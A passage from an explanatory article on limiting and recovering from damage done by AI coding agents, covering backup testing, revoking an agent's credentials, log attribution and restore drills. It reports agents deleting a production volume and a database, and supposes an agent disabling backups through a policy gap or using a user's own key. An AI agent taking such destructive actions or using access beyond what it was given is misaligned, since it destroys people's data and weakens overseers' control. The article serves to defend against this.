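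After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed the interface the agent had used, which deleted volumes at once. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the interface now does too, and Railway also delays deleting a volume's backups. These delays would have let PocketOS undo the deletion immediately.

Grigorev had never fully tested a restore, so he made his own changes. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, plus copies in S3, which keeps old versions of deleted files. Every night at about 3 am, a program builds a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in one table and then stops the database, leaving a recent copy ready to start if production fails. While the database is stopped, he pays only for its storage.

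The test shows that the backup can be restored to a working database, but counting rows also succeeds when there are none, so the program should compare the count with the previous day's. In another thread on Railway's forum, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer called mycal2 reported that restores kept producing empty databases. Someone or something had deleted the rows before the oldest remaining backup was made, so every backup was empty too. Railway eventually reconstructed the records from the deleted data. A company therefore has to keep some backups for longer than it might take to notice a loss.

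### Workday's recovery test

Recovery systems can themselves damage production. Workday makes payroll and timekeeping software that more than 11,500 organisations use. On 13 November 2026, it was checking maintenance work at its disaster recovery site, a second set of systems that can take over if the first fails. Workday told customers that services there had "unexpectedly connected to Production databases" and left data in an inconsistent state, according to Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026). Hochstein says the services wrote to those databases, which is probably right because reading data doesn't make it inconsistent.

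Workday took the affected production systems offline to repair them. Employees couldn't clock in, check their pay or request time off, and International Business Times' *Workday Down?* (2026) reports that Workday also warned of failing jobs and connections to other software. A spokesperson said service was back by 11 am Eastern time on Saturday, almost 18 hours after one customer says the system went offline. Washington University in St. Louis didn't mark its own incident as resolved until that evening. Workday said the outage was not related to a cybersecurity incident, and none of these accounts mention an AI agent.

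Workday hasn't publicly explained how the connection came about. One common cause is that a restored copy of a system keeps the original's settings, including the address and password of the live database. A recovery site therefore needs its own passwords and, during tests, a network that can't reach production. Oracle's *Disaster Recovery Testing* states that Oracle runs its tests on non-production systems.

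Grigorev's nightly test carries a smaller risk of the same kind. It deletes the previous day's copy, so it needs permission to delete databases, and a mistake in the name could make it delete the live one. Either deletion protection on the live database or a permission limited to databases whose names begin with "restore-test" would block that.

### Stopping an agent

Closing the chat window stops the model from writing its next command, but it may not stop a script the agent has already started, and it doesn't stop a request the cloud provider has accepted. When AWS receives a valid request to delete a database, it replies that deletion has begun and does the work afterwards. The deletion continues even if the agent, its laptop and its credential are gone, and AWS has no command to cancel it.

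The person on duty should therefore work outside the chat, in this order:

1. **Revoke the credentials.** Block the agent's role or token first, because this also stops scripts and sub-agents that use it. On AWS, temporary keys keep working until they expire, so the person must also revoke the role's active sessions. They should then send a harmless request with the old credential to check that it fails, and replace any other passwords the agent could read.
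2. **Halt what is still running.** Look for background programs on the agent's machine, pipeline runs, scheduled jobs and unfinished operations at the provider, and cancel those that can be cancelled. Also pause any job that deletes old backups, since it might remove the last good one.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the agent's transcript, the terminal output, the state file and the provider's audit log to storage the agent can't change. AWS's log can run several minutes behind, so the person should collect it again later.

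After a break-in in November 2026, the web hosting company Acquia told customers to permanently delete exposed credentials, not just disable them, and to review the access logs of each service those credentials gave access to (Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026)). Disabling a credential is still a good first step with an agent, because it is quick and easy to reverse. Before deleting the credential, the team should record its identifier, which is needed to search the logs.

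Revoking a credential in the middle of a Terraform run may prevent Terraform from saving its state file to shared storage. Terraform then leaves a copy on the agent's machine, and if someone wipes that machine, the team loses the best record of what Terraform had finished. If the run is deleting production, revoking the credential is still better than letting the run finish.

None of this would have saved the PocketOS volume, which the agent deleted in nine seconds. Stopping an agent quickly mostly prevents further deletions, including those it makes while trying to help.

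### Why the agent shouldn't repair its own damage

The agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed the database while cleaning up after an earlier mistake. Abdelwahab argues that people stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He offers no measurements, and his company had an interest in drawing attention to the agent's part. GitLab's engineer did stop and ask for help, but they had also been repairing something late at night when they wiped the wrong server.

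An agent that has just deleted the wrong database is probably still working from the mistaken assumption that led to the deletion, and it may also destroy what the team needs to recover the data. PostgreSQL, for instance, leaves deleted rows on the disk until a routine clean-up frees the space, so an agent that tidies the database or loads new data could overwrite rows that a specialist might have saved.

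With read-only access, the agent can still list what is missing, find the newest backup and draft the restore commands for an engineer to check and run. A new session is better for this, because the old one still contains the agent's earlier reasoning.

### Telling the agent from its user in the logs

To find everything an agent did, the team has to be able to separate its requests from those of the person it worked for. On AWS, the program that issues the agent's temporary keys can attach two names to them, one for the task and one for the person. Suppose the shop's agent has switched off the orders database's backups, through the gap in its policy. This is an invented, shortened log entry:

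```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-03T02:14:09Z",
  "eventName": "ModifyDBInstance",
  "userIdentity": {
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/shop-db-agent/task-4821",
    "sessionContext": {"sourceIdentity": "maria"}
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "dBInstanceIdentifier": "shop-orders",
    "backupRetentionPeriod": 0
  }
}
```

The long identifier contains the agent's role, `shop-db-agent`, and the task, `task-4821`. The source identity is Maria, who gave the agent the task. The agent can't change the source identity once the keys exist, and the shop can configure the role so that nobody can use it without a source identity. An engineer can search for the task number to find every request the agent made to AWS's control plane during that task.

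If the agent finds Maria's own key on her laptop and uses it, the log entry names only Maria. The team then has to match the times in the log with the commands in the agent's transcript, which is slow and leaves doubt if Maria was working at the same time. AWS's audit log also omits commands sent to the database, such as one that empties a table. For those, the shop has to turn on the database's own log and give the agent its own database user.

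### A restoration drill

Railway advises customers to restore a backup into a scratch database, time the restore and compare each table's row count with production. It recommends doing this immediately and then on a schedule. In its example, the scratch database is on the same server as the live one, so the test checks the backup file but not whether the customer could recover if the server were gone.

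The shop can test more than that in a separate account with no connection to production. Suppose it copies a snapshot to its backup account every hour, and has decided that it can survive three hours without the orders database. At 10:00, the person leading the drill uses a test agent's credential to delete a disposable copy of the database. An engineer who didn't write the recovery procedure then follows it:

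| Deadline | Task | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Revoke the agent's credential | A harmless request with it fails |
| 10:20 | Check for running operations and save the logs | The log identifies the agent, the task and the person behind it |
| 10:30 | Start restoring from the backup account | The engineer needs neither a production credential nor the provider's help |
| 12:30 | Check the restored data | The newest order is from 8:30 or later, and the row counts match the shop's separate hourly record |
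| 13:00 | Place a test order | The order goes through, and no email or payment request leaves the test network |

The 8:30 limit allows for an hour between snapshots and half an hour to copy one. At 1,000 orders an hour, the shop could lose up to 1,500 orders, which it would have to reconstruct from its payment company's records. With a single backup at 2:00 each night, it would lose 8,000.

The test network should block outgoing messages, so that nobody has to remove the settings that send them. GitLab's staging process deleted webhooks, the automatic messages that GitLab sends to other programs, from its staging copies for safety. After the outage, engineers had to recover the webhooks separately from another copy.

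The shop should repeat the drill every three months and after each upgrade of the database software, since a version mismatch broke GitLab's exports. If the test order doesn't go through until 14:20, the shop has failed the drill, even if every row is there. It then has to speed up the restore, perhaps with faster disks, or accept that a deleted database will stop sales for more than four hours.
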